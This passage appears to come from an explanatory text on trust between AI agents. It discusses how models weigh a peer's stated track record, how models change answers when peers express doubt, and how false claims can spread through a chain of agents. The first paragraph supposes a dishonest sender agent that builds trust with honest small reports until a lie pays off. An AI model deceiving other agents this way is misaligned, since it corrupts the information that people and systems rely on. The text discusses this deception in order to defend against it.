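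The models that Batra and colleagues tested gave more weight to a peer's stated track record than to its professional status. This is sensible, but the track record was only a description in the text, which a dishonest sender could write as easily as a job title. The receiver needs its own log of the sender's past behavior, tied to an identity it has verified. Even such a log offers limited protection against a sender that reports small matters honestly until a lie becomes worthwhile.

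Asking again takes another message and helps most with misunderstandings, such as confusion over which row is row 1. It helps less with errors a model makes consistently, because a second query or another copy of the model may repeat them. A changed answer also does not prove that the first was wrong. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, models changed 25.3 per cent of their answers after hearing from six peers who all said they were unsure.

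Systems should still allow such questions. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a false claim can seem better supported as agents pass it along, especially if no agent has the job of challenging it. The most useful questions require a fresh observation to answer. In the bridge example, it would be better to ask an agent on the far bank what it can see than to have a second model read the first one's photograph, because the second model is likely to make the same mistake.
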